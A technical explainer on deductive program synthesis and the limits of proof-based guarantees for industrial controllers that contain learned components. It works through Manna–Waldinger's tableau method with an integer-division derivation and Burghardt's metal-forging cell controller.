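# Deductive program synthesis for industrial controllers with learned components: what it can guarantee and where it stops

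## Industrial controllers, learned components and what a guarantee is

Deductive program synthesis constructs a program by proof. An engineer formally specifies what the program must do, proves that a suitable output exists for every admissible input, and extracts the program from the proof. Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger set out the method between 1978 and 1980. *Experiences in Developing Time-Critical Systems* (Burghardt, 1994) applied it to a metal-forging cell, in a proof that also covered the machinery. Factories and process plants now also contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. What can a proof still guarantee about an installation that contains them?

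A proof guarantees a property relative to a specification and a plant model. The specification is a formal statement of what the controller, or the whole installation, must achieve. The plant model is a set of formal assumptions about how the machinery behaves. People write both, and no proof can check either against the actual factory.

### The control loop

A controller is the program or circuit that reads sensors and commands motors, valves or other actuators. The plant is the physical machinery it controls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how they fit together in its 2023 guide to operational technology, which is computing that acts on physical equipment. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to the controller. The controller compares the reading with a set-point, the target value (80 °C for a tank, say), and works out a command.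 The actuator carries out the command, the plant changes, and the sensor measures again. One cycle of this loop can take milliseconds or minutes.

Loops can also be nested. A supervisory controller may set a pipe's target flow at 40 litres a minute and pass that number as a set-point to a faster loop below it, which opens and closes the valve until the flow matches. Large refineries and power stations use this arrangement throughout, with a supervisor sending set-points to many field controllers and collecting data from them.

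The lowest level of an industrial control system is often a programmable logic controller, or PLC, an industrial computer whose memory holds instructions for logic, timing, counting, arithmetic and feedback control. A PLC typically works in cycles: it reads all its inputs, executes its program once, writes all its outputs and starts again. On a small assembly line, it may be the only controller.

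Hazardous processes usually have a safety instrumented system in addition to the ordinary control system. Its sensors, logic and actuators serve only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST notes that engineers often keep it independent so that a failure of the ordinary control system does not disable it, though some modern designs let the two communicate. Such a plant therefore has two controllers, and a theorem about one does not cover the other.

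### Safety and liveness

Take one rule: a press may close only when no robot arm is inside it. Write closing(t) for "the press is closing at time t" and inside(t) for "an arm is inside at time t". The rule is then

∀t ¬(closing(t) ∧ inside(t)),

or in words, at no time is the press closing with an arm inside. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. If a run of the machine breaks it, there is a definite moment at which it does so, and a recording up to that moment settles the matter.

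A press that never closes obeys the rule perfectly. Computer Things, a newsletter on software, makes the general point that a system which just sits there satisfies every safety property. So the specification also needs a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens:

∀t (loaded(t) → ∃t′ ≥ t pressed(t′)).

Whenever someone or something loads a blank, the press eventually presses it. No finite recording can refute this, because the pressing might still be to come. Add a deadline, "within 20 seconds", and the requirement becomes a safety property, since the clock now supplies a moment of failure. (The word has a narrower meaning here than on the shop floor. A safety property need not concern injury, and protecting people can depend on liveness, as when a relief valve must open.)

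The two kinds call for different proofs. Safety is usually proved with an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For example, the controller might let the press close only if the arm is outside, and let the arm enter only if the press is not closing. These checks do not ensure "never both". When the press is open and the arm is outside, a request to close and a request to enter can arrive in the same PLC cycle. Both checks use the readings from the start of the cycle, so both pass, and the next state has an arm in a closing press. The proof that every step preserves "never both" fails at this step, which identifies the case to repair, and giving the arm priority repairs it.

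A liveness proof relies on a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of operations a blank still has to go through. With the repair in place, the arm always gets priority, so if it requests entry in every cycle, the press never closes. The controller is now safe but may be useless. Safety and liveness often conflict in this way.

### Testing, verifying, synthesising

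Each test covers one run of the controller on chosen inputs, and the number of possible runs grows very quickly. Twenty on/off sensors allow about a million combinations of readings in one cycle and about a trillion over two. A test suite will catch the flaw in the press controller only if it includes simultaneous requests. Unlike a proof, a test on the real machine can expose errors in the plant model.

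Verification starts from an existing program and proves that all its runs, within the model, meet the specification. A tool can do this by exploring every reachable state, or a person or theorem prover can do it by deduction. In synthesis, the engineer starts without a program and proves that one satisfying the specification exists. The proof is constructive, so it produces the program together with the proof that it meets the specification.

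Synthesis and verification end with the same theorem but differ in where the program came from. In practice the difference can be small. Burghardt conceded that he had mostly verified a circuit he already had in mind, because the intermediate proof goals gave few hints about which part to insert next. This doesn't make the circuit any less correct, but it weakens the case for synthesis as a way to save labour, since somebody still had to invent the design.

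### The conditional form of a guarantee

Every such theorem has a condition in front of it. With A for the assumptions and S for the specification, it reads: if A holds, every run satisfies S. Slightly more formally, for every run r of the controller together with its plant,

A(r) → S(r).

A contains the plant model. It also contains assumptions that engineers may not write down, for instance that sensor readings are correct and that the hardware executes the program as written.

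Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, set out a version of this for a neural network that controls a machine. Their model has a set of initial states, a set of unsafe states and a function f describing the physics. If the machine is in state s at step t and receives command c, its next state is

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + f(sₜ, cₜ) × Δt,

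where Δt is the length of a step. S then requires that no run ever enters an unsafe state. A requires that the run begins in one of the initial states and that f describes the machine correctly. Shi and colleagues generate a small program, a kind of monitor, that replaces the network's unsafe commands with safe ones, and they report that on eight control systems it corrected all of them. The result is a strong one, and it is relative to f. If f describes an unladen quadcopter and the real one carries a parcel, its flight falls outside the theorem.

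When assumption A is false, a run may satisfy S or violate it, because an implication with a false condition is true whatever follows. In the press example, the proof above implicitly assumed that the arm was inside the press from the moment the controller sent it there. A real arm takes time to travel, and during that time the sensor still reports "outside". The check therefore passes, and the press starts to close while the arm is on its way in. The failure comes entirely from the false assumption, since the proof is valid and the program runs as written.

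Even a small error in A voids the guarantee. If A is that the arm arrives within one second, but a worn motor takes 1.1 seconds, the theorem gives no bound on the consequences. To allow for such delays, an engineer has to weaken A (for example, to "the arm arrives within two seconds") and prove the result again. The new theorem is stronger because it assumes less, but the press usually runs more slowly.

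Dropping A altogether is rarely possible. If the arm sensor can report anything, the only controller certain to protect the arm is one that never closes the press, and the liveness requirement rules that controller out. *Efficient Reactive Synthesis* (2024) works through the example of a small production cell with two robot arms and a press. The method extracted four assumptions about the cell's surroundings, and adding them made the requirements realizable, meaning that some controller could meet them. Assumptions are therefore part of the design, and somebody has to make sure that the plant satisfies them.

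### Four roles for learned components

Learned components enter plants at several levels. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies place predictive models mainly on the operational side, from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and large language models mainly in the business systems above. For proof, a component's level matters less than the kind of output it produces, which can be a perception, a set-point, an actuator command or program text.

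A perceiving component turns a camera image or a sensor trace into a statement such as "arm outside". Siemens markets one that combines Basler cameras with models running on shop-floor computers for real-time detection. It advertises a first-pass yield of 90% across more than 100 product variants. That figure counts good products, so readers cannot work out from it how often the detector misreads an image. Misreadings matter more when the detector protects people, and *Autonomy Demands Safety* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that AI is already pushing machine-safety systems towards closer and less predictable contact between people and machines. In the conditional form, perception belongs to A, because the proof assumes that the arm is outside when the detector reports "outside". Proving the control logic does not make that assumption true. The relevant guarantees are proofs about the network itself,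 together with evidence about the conditions under which it errs.

There is more room for a guarantee when the learned component only picks set-points and a conventional loop pursues them. In the mildest form, which CISA lists among current and potential uses, the model recommends a set-point and an operator decides. If ordinary logic clips every recommendation to a fixed range, an engineer can try to prove that the loop stays safe for any value in that range. If the proof succeeds, a poor choice by the model wastes energy but endangers no one. The proof has to cover sequences of set-points as well as single ones, because a target that jumps between two harmless values can still drive a slow process past its limits. The guarantee applies to the proved logic around the model, so the model can stay a black box.

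The clearest recent case of a learned component controlling an industrial process is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were controlling acid gas removal there, the step that uses an amine solution to strip gases such as hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) and evaluated them. It then connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep that system's safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and operators intervened far less often.

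These gains are real, but the evidence for safety comes from testing. The simulator plays the same role as A in a theorem, because the agents' good behaviour in simulation carries over to the plant only as far as the simulator resembles it. Yokogawa calls the control direct but does not specify whether the agents move valves or adjust the set-points of lower-level loops, so it is unclear how much conventional logic sits between the agents and the plant. CISA urges caution with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice, and it asks for a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

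Two kinds of guarantee suit this role: a monitor that blocks unsafe commands and hands over to a simple proved controller, or a proof about the network. Bouvier (2026), in *The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust*, warns that software updates can change how AI-enabled machines behave and so complicate safety validation. Retraining a network produces a new function, which needs a new proof. A proof about the monitor can remain valid after retraining if it holds for any command the network might issue.

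Learned components also write the controller's code. Siemens sells an AI agent for this, the Eigen Engineering Agent, which has been generally available since 20 April 2026, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026). Siemens piloted it with over 100 companies in 19 countries. One of them, Prism Systems in the United States, used it to create, modify and import code in SCL, a text language for PLCs. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, the agent writes test routines, fixes compile errors and revises its own work, and engineers review the output. These checks are all testing and inspection. Compiling shows that a program is well formed, but not that it will keep the press from closing on the arm.

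In early December 2026, competitors Rockwell Automation and the chipmaker NVIDIA demonstrated a PLC-coding agent that runs on local hardware. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) notes that the companies gave no results for code quality or safety validation.

Even so, deductive methods have the most to offer in this role. CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they are unreliable and can fabricate answers. A model that writes code makes no decisions while the plant runs. It produces an ordinary PLC program with fixed logic, which an engineer can prove against S, under A, before anyone loads it onto a controller. Whether the proof holds does not depend on who or what wrote the code. If a model also proposes the proof, a checker can verify each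 step, so nobody has to trust the model on that point either, but the engineer still has to get A and S right.

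## How a proof becomes a program: the Manna–Waldinger method

Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, start from specifications of one fixed form (the journal version, Manna and Waldinger (1980), has the same title):

f(a): find z such that R(a, z), where P(a).

Here f is the wanted program, a is its input and z its output. P(a) is the input condition, which marks out the inputs that the program has to handle. R(a, z) is the output condition, which relates a correct output to its input. For the whole-number square root, the specification is

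sqrt(n): find z such that z is an integer and z² ≤ n < (z + 1)², where n is an integer and 0 ≤ n.

For n = 10, only z = 3 qualifies. The specification determines the answer but contains no method for computing it. Specifications may also use phrases such as "for all" and "for some", which a computer cannot evaluate in general.

To obtain f, the engineer proves the theorem

for all a, if P(a) then for some z, R(a, z).

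The program's guarantee has the same form as the controller guarantee A(r) → S(r), with P(a) as the assumption. If an input violates P(a), the program may return anything or never finish.

### Why the proof has to be constructive

Some proofs show that an output exists without giving a way to find it. Suppose the input a is the text of a program, and the specification requires z = 1 if that program eventually stops and z = 0 if it runs forever. A suitable z exists because the program either stops or doesn't. But the program this argument suggests, "if a stops then 1 else 0", cannot run, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can carry out that test for every a.

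In the informal tutorial *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis*, Manna and Waldinger (1992) require the proof that an output exists to be "sufficiently constructive", meaning that it must also indicate a method for computing that output. They keep ordinary logic, including the principle that every statement is either true or false, and restrict the program instead. A derivation is complete only when its program consists entirely of primitives, which are operations that the target language can execute.

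For a controller, the primitives would be things like sensor readings, comparisons and commands. Such a program can test whether the arm sensor reads "outside" but not whether the arm is outside, since the controller has access to the arm only through the sensor.

### The tableau

Proof and program grow together in a table with three columns, the deductive tableau. (The 1978 report uses the logician's word "sequent".) Each row holds either an assertion, which the proof may use, or a goal, which it tries to establish. A row may also have an output entry, the piece of program built so far. The initial tableau comes straight from the specification:

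| Assertions | Goals | Output |
|---|---|---|
| P(a) | | |
| | R(a, z) | z |

The input a is a constant that stands for whatever input arrives, so the prover cannot choose its value. The output z is a variable, which the prover may replace with any term that helps complete the proof.

An instance of a row is the row with its variables replaced by terms. The tableau means that if all instances of all the assertions are true, then some instance of at least one goal is true. The assertions are joined by "and" and the goals by "or", so proving one goal is enough.

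Output entries have a meaning of their own, on which the whole method depends: whenever an instance of a goal is true, the same instance of its output entry satisfies the specification. The initial goal has this property trivially. If R(a, 5) is true, then 5 is a correct output, because that is what R means. (For an assertion with an output entry, the entry is correct whenever the assertion is false. Such rows are rare.)

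Every rule adds rows and leaves the old ones in place. The derivation ends when it reaches the goal "true" with an output entry t made only of primitives. The program is then f(a) = t.

### Splitting and rewriting

Splitting rules break a row into its logical parts. The assertion "0 ≤ i and 0 < j" yields two assertions, 0 ≤ i and 0 < j. A goal "F or G" yields two separate goals. A goal "if F then G" yields the assertion F and the goal G, because a proof of it can assume F and then prove G. Each new row keeps the output entry of the original. A goal "F and G" does not split, because goals are alternatives and the derivation could finish after proving F without proving G.

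Knowledge about numbers, lists or other subject matter enters mostly as transformation rules of the form

r ⇒ s if C,

which allow s to replace r wherever condition C holds. The rules work in one direction only. With x + 0 ⇒ x in the system and its reverse left out, expressions get simpler and nobody has to worry about a derivation that keeps adding zeros.

A rule seldom matches a row letter for letter. Unification finds the substitution that makes two expressions identical, and it picks the most general one, which commits the variables no further than necessary. In an example from the 1978 report, the goal is "a divides z and b divides z", with output entry z + 1. One rule rewrites "u divides 0" to "true" if u is a nonzero integer. To match "a divides z" with "u divides 0", unification replaces u with a and z with 0. It makes the replacement throughout the row, and the condition of the rule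 joins the goal:

a is a nonzero integer and b divides 0, with output entry 0 + 1.

The logical step has also changed the program, from z + 1 to 0 + 1. The method builds most of a program this way, as a by-product of matching formulas.

### Resolution and the if-then-else

Resolution combines two rows that share a subsentence. Take two goals, F and G, both containing the subsentence Q. Write F[true] for F with Q replaced by "true", and G[false] for G with Q replaced by "false". Resolution adds the goal

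F[true] and G[false].

Suppose this new goal is true. If Q happens to be true, then F is the same as F[true], so F is true and its output entry t₁ is correct. If Q is false, then G is true and its output entry t₂ is correct. The proof does not need to know which case applies, since the program can find out when it runs. The new row therefore gets the output entry

if Q then t₁ else t₂.

A simplified press controller shows the rule at work. Let a be the current sensor readings, and let the specification ask for a command z that is "close" if the arm sensor reads outside and "hold" if it doesn't:

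(z = hold or outside(a)) and (z = close or not outside(a)).

Replacing z with "close" reduces the goal to outside(a), with output entry "close". Replacing z with "hold" reduces the original goal to "not outside(a)", with output entry "hold". Resolving these two goals on outside(a) gives "true and not false", which is simply "true", and the output entry is

if outside(a) then close else hold.

The same idea works with assertions. A goal F and an assertion G give the new goal "F[true] and not G[false]". If the goal is "0 ≤ i and i < j" and 0 ≤ i is an assertion, the result is "(true and i < j) and not false", which simplifies to i < j, so the known fact has removed part of the goal. When only one of the two rows has an output entry, the new row keeps that entry with the unifying substitution applied, and no conditional is added. Two assertions F and G combine into the new assertion "F[true]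 or G[false]".

The logician J. A. Robinson's original resolution rule, published in 1965, accepted only sentences converted to a standard format, a conjunction of clauses. Manna and Waldinger's version, called non-clausal resolution, works inside sentences of any form. They considered this essential for combining resolution with mathematical induction.

### Polarity

Many resolution steps are legal but useless. Take the goal "P and Q" and the assertion "if R then Q". Putting "true" for Q in the goal and "false" for Q in the assertion gives

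(P and true) and not (if R then false),

which reduces to "P and R". This is sensible backward reasoning: since R implies Q, it is enough to prove P and R. The opposite replacement is legal too, but gives

not (if R then true) and (P and false),

which reduces to "false", a goal that nobody can prove.

The polarity strategy rules out such steps in advance by giving every subsentence a sign. A goal is positive and an assertion is negative. Each part of a sentence has the same sign as the whole, except that "not" reverses the sign of what follows it and "if … then" reverses the sign of the "if" part. A step may replace a subsentence with "true" in a goal or assertion only if the subsentence is positive in at least one place there, and with "false" only if it is negative in at least one place there. In the example, Q is positive in the goal and negative in the assertion, so the strategy allows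 only the useful replacement. Manna and Waldinger also give a goal and an assertion that can be resolved in four ways, of which three produce "false" and the strategy permits only the fourth.

Even with the restriction, every valid sentence of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "for some", has a derivation, but finding it can still take a very long search.

### Induction and the recursive call

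The rules so far can build only programs that may branch but never repeat steps. Well-founded induction adds repetition. An ordering ≺ is well-founded if no sequence can descend in it forever. The usual order on the nonnegative integers is well-founded. For example, counting down by threes from 7 gives 4, then 1, and must stop there. The usual order on all the integers is not well-founded, because the same count can continue through −2 and −5 without end.

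To prove a statement for an arbitrary a, induction allows the proof to assume it for everything below a. In the tableau, this assumption becomes a new assertion:

if u ≺ a then (if P(u) then R(u, f(u))).

The f in this formula is the program under construction. The assertion means that f works on every legal input smaller than a. When the proof resolves a goal against this assertion, unification can replace the output variable z with f(t) for some term t, which puts a recursive call in the output entry. The new goal still contains the conditions t ≺ a, which ensures that the recursion ends, and P(t), which ensures that the call receives a legal input.

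To avoid overloading the tableau with induction hypotheses, Manna and Waldinger add one only when a new row repeats part of the initial goal with another term in place of the input. This repetition suggests that the remaining problem is a smaller version of the original.

Two earlier systems that wrote programs by theorem proving had trouble with loops and recursion, according to the 1978 report, because induction was hard to express in the resolution of the time. Green (1969), in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, had extended resolution so that a prover could construct an object meeting a condition as well as answer yes or no. His system, QA3, also wrote simple programs, as he reported in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*. Waldinger and Lee (1969), in *PROW*, described the other system, which wrote programs in LISP.

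Later theorem provers could do induction but no longer handled existential quantifiers ("for some"), and without them a proof yields no output. Most synthesis systems had by then turned to rewriting the specification directly. One of these, Manna and Waldinger's DEDALUS, needed separate mechanisms for conditionals and for recursive calls, whereas the proof rules of their tableau method produce both.

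### Deriving integer division

Manna and Waldinger's main example is a program for dividing whole numbers:

div(i, j): find y such that, for some z, i = y·j + z and 0 ≤ z and z < j, where 0 ≤ i and 0 < j.

The quotient is y and the remainder is z. The original derivation has 19 rows. The table below keeps 11 of them, with their original numbers, and omits 8 that are background facts, such as "u ≤ v or v < u", or intermediate simplifications.

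| Row | Assertion | Goal | Output | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ≤ i and 0 < j | | | input condition |
| 2 | | i = y·j + z and 0 ≤ z and z < j | y | output condition |
| 7 | | i = 0 + z and 0 ≤ z and z < j | 0 | 0·v ⇒ 0, applied to row 2 |
| 10 | | i < j | 0 | row 7 simplified, using 0 ≤ i |
| 11 | | i = y₁·j + j + z and 0 ≤ z and z < j | y₁ + 1 | (u + 1)·v ⇒ u·v + v, applied to row 2 |
| 12 | | i − j = y₁·j + z and 0 ≤ z and z < j | y₁ + 1 | j moved across the equals sign |
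| 13 | induction hypothesis | | | recurrence of row 2 in row 12 |
| 15 | | 0 < j and 0 ≤ i − j and (i − j, j) ≺ (i, j) | div(i − j, j) + 1 | row 12 resolved with row 13 |
| 17 | | j ≤ i | div(i − j, j) + 1 | ordering chosen, row 15 simplified |
| 18 | | not (i < j) | div(i − j, j) + 1 | row 17 resolved with "u ≤ v or v < u" |
| 19 | | true | if i < j then 0 else div(i − j, j) + 1 | row 10 resolved with row 18 |

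The derivation uses row 2 twice. It first sets y = 0, because the definition of multiplication has a simple rule for 0·v. The equation then forces the remainder z to be i, leaving only the condition i < j. Row 10 therefore means that if i is less than j, the quotient is 0.

The derivation then goes back to row 2 and tries a quotient of the form y₁ + 1. After some rearrangement, row 12 is an exact copy of the original goal with i − j in place of i. (The change from y to y₁ is only a change of name.) This recurrence triggers the induction hypothesis in row 13:

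if (u₁, u₂) ≺ (i, j) then, if 0 ≤ u₁ and 0 < u₂, then u₁ = div(u₁, u₂)·u₂ + h(u₁, u₂) and 0 ≤ h(u₁, u₂) and h(u₁, u₂) < u₂.

The new symbol h stands for the remainder, which the specification requires to exist but does not require the program to return. Resolving row 12 with this hypothesis replaces y₁ with div(i − j, j) and z with h(i − j, j), so the output entry y₁ + 1 becomes div(i − j, j) + 1. Nobody has written a program for h, so it would be unacceptable in the finished program, but it does not appear in this output entry because the entry does not contain z.

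Up to this point ≺ could be any well-founded ordering on pairs. The derivation now chooses to compare only the first numbers of the pairs, which must be nonnegative. The requirement (i − j, j) ≺ (i, j) then comes down to i − j < i, which follows from 0 < j. Of all the conditions, only j ≤ i is left. The last resolution merges the two cases into

div(i, j) = if i < j then 0 else div(i − j, j) + 1.

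On 7 and 3 the program runs as follows:

div(7, 3) = div(4, 3) + 1 = div(1, 3) + 1 + 1 = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

This is correct, because 7 = 2·3 + 1 and the remainder 1 lies between 0 and 3.

The program can fail when its inputs violate the input condition. The call div(7, 0) expands to div(7, 0) + 1, then to div(7, 0) + 1 + 1, and never returns. The proof used 0 < j to show that each call is smaller than the one before, and that step fails when j = 0. The call div(−1, 3) returns 0, but the remainder would then have to be −1, which the specification forbids. This call violates the assumption 0 ≤ i, which the proof used on the way to row 10. The second failure is arguably worse for an engineer, since the program gives no sign that anything went wrong.

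The same proof also yields a program for the remainder. If the output entry of row 2 is z instead of y, the logical steps stay as they are and the last row contains

rem(i, j) = if i < j then i else rem(i − j, j).

*Program synthesis* (2017), a set of lecture slides from Tallinn University of Technology, shows a tableau with two output columns for specifications that require two results. With y in one column and z in the other, a single derivation would produce both programs.

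### Why the extracted program is correct

The argument is an invariant proof like the one for the press, but it uses rows of a tableau instead of machine steps. The invariant is that if an instance of a goal is true, the same instance of its output entry satisfies the specification. The initial goal has this property, so we only need to check that every rule preserves it.

Splitting preserves the link between a true goal and a correct entry because "F or G" is true whenever F is, so an entry that is correct for "F or G" is also correct for F. A transformation rule replaces r with s only where the two are equal or equivalent, and the new goal includes the condition for that. If the new goal is true, the old goal is therefore true under the same substitution, and its entry is correct. For two goals, resolution preserves the link by treating the cases where Q is true and where Q is false separately.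 For a goal F and a true assertion G, the new goal contains "not G[false]". If the new goal is true, Q must be true, because G would be false if Q were false. F is then also true, and its entry is correct.

The final goal is "true", which is true for every legal input. Its output entry therefore satisfies the specification for every legal input.

The induction hypothesis needs justification because it assumes that the program works on smaller inputs before this has been proved. Suppose the finished program failed on some legal input, either by returning a wrong answer or by not returning. Because the ordering is well-founded, there would be a failing input a with no failing input below it. The program works on everything smaller than a, so the hypothesis is true for a. Every assertion in the tableau is then true for a, so the program's output for a is correct. This contradicts the assumption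 that a is a failing input, so the program works on every legal input.

Manna and Waldinger concluded in *The Origin of the Binary-Search Paradigm* (1985) that if the specification correctly reflects the programmer's intentions, "no further verification or testing is required". Their argument supports this for the derivation itself, but it also relies on background facts and transformation rules, which people write and the tableau takes as given. If someone entered the rule 0·v ⇒ v by mistake, row 7 would contain i = j + z, and the derived program would return 0 whenever j ≤ i < 2j. It would give 0 for 4 divided by 3, even though every derivation step after the wrong rule was valid.

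Ayari and Basin, in *Interpretation of the Deductive Tableau in HOL*, reduced this dependence for the proof rules. They used the existing higher-order logic of Isabelle, an interactive theorem prover, to derive rules that can simulate the tableau's, instead of adding them as axioms. They then rebuilt many of Manna and Waldinger's published examples as machine-checked proofs and derived the sorting program quicksort in 23 interactive steps. In their version, an induction proof can also construct its well-founded ordering as it proceeds, whereas the original tableau requires the user to choose one from a fixed set.

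### What the method left open

The 1978 report describes the rules but not how to choose among them, which is a large omission. Nothing in the tableau indicates that one should apply the rule for 0·v to row 2 and then, separately, the rule for (u + 1)·v. Applying the second rule again to row 11 would give i = y₂·j + j + j + z, which is valid but leads away from the short proof. Someone who already knows how to divide will pick the right steps easily, so the quotient example is weak evidence that the method can discover programs by itself.

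Manna and Waldinger designed the rules with an implementation in mind, but none existed. They produced the tableaux in their papers by hand, including the much larger one in *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm* (1981). A theorem prover automatically found a proof for a unification program only much later, as Waldinger (2024) reports in *Automating the Derivation of Unification Algorithms*.

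Efficiency is also outside the proof. The derived division program subtracts j once per call, so dividing 1,000,000 by 1 takes a million recursive calls. It is correct all the same, because the specification does not mention time. A different proof of the same theorem can give a much faster program, and Manna and Waldinger came across a striking case of this in 1985. Their specification asked for an approximate square root of r within a tolerance ε:

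z² ≤ r and not ((z + ε)² ≤ r), with output entry z.

They resolved this goal with a renamed copy of itself. Matching z² ≤ r in one copy with (z + ε)² ≤ r in the other gave

z² ≤ r and not ((z + 2ε)² ≤ r), with output entry: if (z + ε)² ≤ r then z + ε else z.

The program therefore only needs to find an estimate with twice the tolerance and then decide which half of the interval contains the root. This is the central idea of binary search, and it appeared after a single resolution step. Adding induction produces a program that calls itself with doubled tolerance until the tolerance is large enough for 0 to be an acceptable answer. If the program stores and reuses each result, the number of calls grows only with the logarithm of max(r, 1)/ε. Manna and Waldinger had never seen a program of this form and at first suspected an error in the derivation. They derived binary-search programs for the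 quotient in the same way.

The program's efficiency depends on which proof is found, and the tableau method does not select for faster programs. A correct program may be useless if it is too slow for a controller that has to respond within one PLC cycle. Putting the time limit into the specification would address this, but it requires a formal account of how long each primitive takes.

The most important restriction for industrial use is that the 1978 report covers only applicative programs, which take an input, return an output and have no side effects. A single PLC cycle fits this description because it takes in readings and returns commands, but a series of cycles does not, because each command moves machinery and so changes the readings that follow. The press, the arm and the passage of time are not represented in f, P or R, so Burghardt had to write them into the theorem to use the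 method on a production cell.

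## A metal-forging cell derived from its specification, machinery included

The production cell is a real installation in a metal-processing plant in Karlsruhe. In 1989 the Forschungszentrum Informatik (FZI), a research centre there, built a small working model of it. Lindner's *Task Description* made the model a shared exercise for formal methods researchers, who were to develop control software for it and prove the software correct. *Formal development of reactive systems* (Lewerentz and Lindner, 1995) collects the results, including a chapter by Burghardt. Garavel and Serwe (2017), in *The Unheralded Value of the Multiway Rendezvous*, count 18 methods in that book and nearly 28 in all.

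### The cell and its requirements

A feed belt carries each metal blank to an elevating rotary table, which lifts it and turns it by about 45 degrees so the robot can pick it up. The robot has two arms at a right angle to each other, each with an electromagnet at its end. Arm 1 carries the blank from the table to the press, and arm 2 carries the forged plate from the press to the deposit belt. With two arms, the robot can fetch the next blank while the press is working. The arms are at different heights and cannot move up or down, so the press needs three positions: low for unloading by arm 2, middle for loading by arm 1 and high for pressing. In the FZI model, a travelling crane then returns the plate to the feed belt so demonstrations can run without an operator.

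The controller commands 13 actuators: ten electric motors and three electromagnets. It reads 14 sensors: seven switches, five potentiometers and two photoelectric cells. The switches and photoelectric cells detect yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the press is in its middle position. The potentiometers measure continuous quantities, such as how far an arm extends.

Lindner sorts the safety requirements into four classes, a classification he credits to Burghardt.

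| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Limits of movement | The press must not move down when the switch for its lower position is on. |
| Collisions | The press may close only when no robot arm is inside it. |
| Dropped blanks | Arm 1 may switch off its magnet only when it points towards the press and reaches it. |
| Separation of blanks | Nobody may put a new blank on the feed belt until a photocell confirms that the last one has reached the end. |

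The strongest liveness requirement is that every blank on the feed belt eventually returns to it forged. Lindner offered these requirements as a pool of ideas and did not expect every contributor to prove them all, which matters when comparing the results.

### Describing the machines in logic

Burghardt wanted the specification to follow the informal description sentence by sentence, so that a reader could check each formula against its own sentence without looking at the others. He used ordinary first-order logic and made time an explicit parameter, so that extends₁(r, t) means "robot r is extending arm 1 at time t". Time is continuous, and positions are points in three-dimensional space.

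The specification has 80 axioms in eight modules, although the printed counts per module add up to 81. Of these, 24 describe the robot, 12 the table and 9 the press. Another 14 cover mathematics and physics, and 8 describe circuit parts. Each module describes an aspect of the factory, and none corresponds to a part of the controller.

The overall goal is that an unforged blank on the feed belt eventually appears, forged, on the deposit belt. Because of the crane, the plates in the FZI model only circulate, and Burghardt could not find a goal formula for such a cell that ruled out an empty factory. He therefore gave the crane an imaginary ability to turn forged plates back into unforged ones, and set separate goals for the crane as consumer and the rest of the cell as producer.

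The "program" to be derived is an electronic circuit, with parts like those of TTL, a family of digital logic chips. Burghardt modeled each part as a function that takes time-varying signals and returns another. A circuit is therefore a nested expression, like the programs that Manna and Waldinger derived. He ignored the parts' switching times. He also ruled out feedback wires, because a signal that depends on itself, such as x = and(a, x), unfolds into the endless expression and(a, and(a, and(a, …))). Circuits that need memory use flip-flops, which are one-bit stores with internal feedback.

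### Deriving a controller for one arm

Burghardt's worked example is much smaller than the cell. The task is to extend arm 1 until it reaches the rotary table. Write L(t) for the length of the arm at time t, measured horizontally from the robot's turning centre to the magnet, and D for the distance from the turning centre to the table. The theorem to prove is

there is an r₀ such that, for every t₀, there is a t for which: if L(t₀) ≤ D, then L(t) = D.

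The term r₀ is a robot together with its wiring, written in full as r(c₁, …, c₈, s₁, s₂, s₃), where the eight c's are control inputs and the three s's are sensor outputs. For example, c₁ extends arm 1, and s₁ gives the arm's length. Finding r₀ means finding what to connect to c₁.

The proof draws on facts from three modules:

- **Extension.** If L(t) ≤ d and d is at most the arm's maximum length, then there is a time t₂ with two properties. If the arm extends throughout the interval [t, t₂), then L(t₂) = d. And L stays below d throughout [t, t₂). (The interval includes t but not t₂.)
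- **Motor and sensor.** The arm extends exactly when c₁ is 1, and s₁ always equals L.
- **Layout.** The robot stands at its assigned place, and D is at most the arm's maximum length.
- **Trigger.** The circuit part trigger(c, v) outputs 1 exactly when signal c is below the threshold v.

The derivation assumes L(t₀) ≤ D and takes seven steps, shown here with Burghardt's numbers. The third column shows only the part of the output entry for the one input that changes.

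| Step | Statement | Wired to c₁ | Obtained from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | If the arm extends throughout [t₀, t₂), then L(t₂) = D; and L < D throughout [t₀, t₂) | open | extension and layout |
| 52 | If the arm extends throughout [t₀, t₂), then L(t₂) = D | open | first half of 51 |
| 53 | L < D throughout [t₀, t₂) | open | second half of 51 |
| 54 | If c₁ = 1 throughout [t₀, t₂), then L(t₂) = D | open | 52 and motor |
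| 55 | If c < D throughout [t₀, t₂), then L(t₂) = D | trigger(c, D) | 54 and trigger |
| 56 | If L < D throughout [t₀, t₂), then L(t₂) = D | trigger(s₁, D) | 55 and sensor |
| 57 | L(t₂) = D | trigger(s₁, D) | 56 and 53 |

The circuit appears in steps 55 and 56. Applying the trigger axiom replaces the unknown signal c₁, by unification, with the output of a trigger whose own input c is still unknown. Applying the sensor axiom then replaces c with s₁. The finished circuit connects the length sensor to the motor through a single trigger, so the motor runs while the reading is below D and stops when the reading reaches D.

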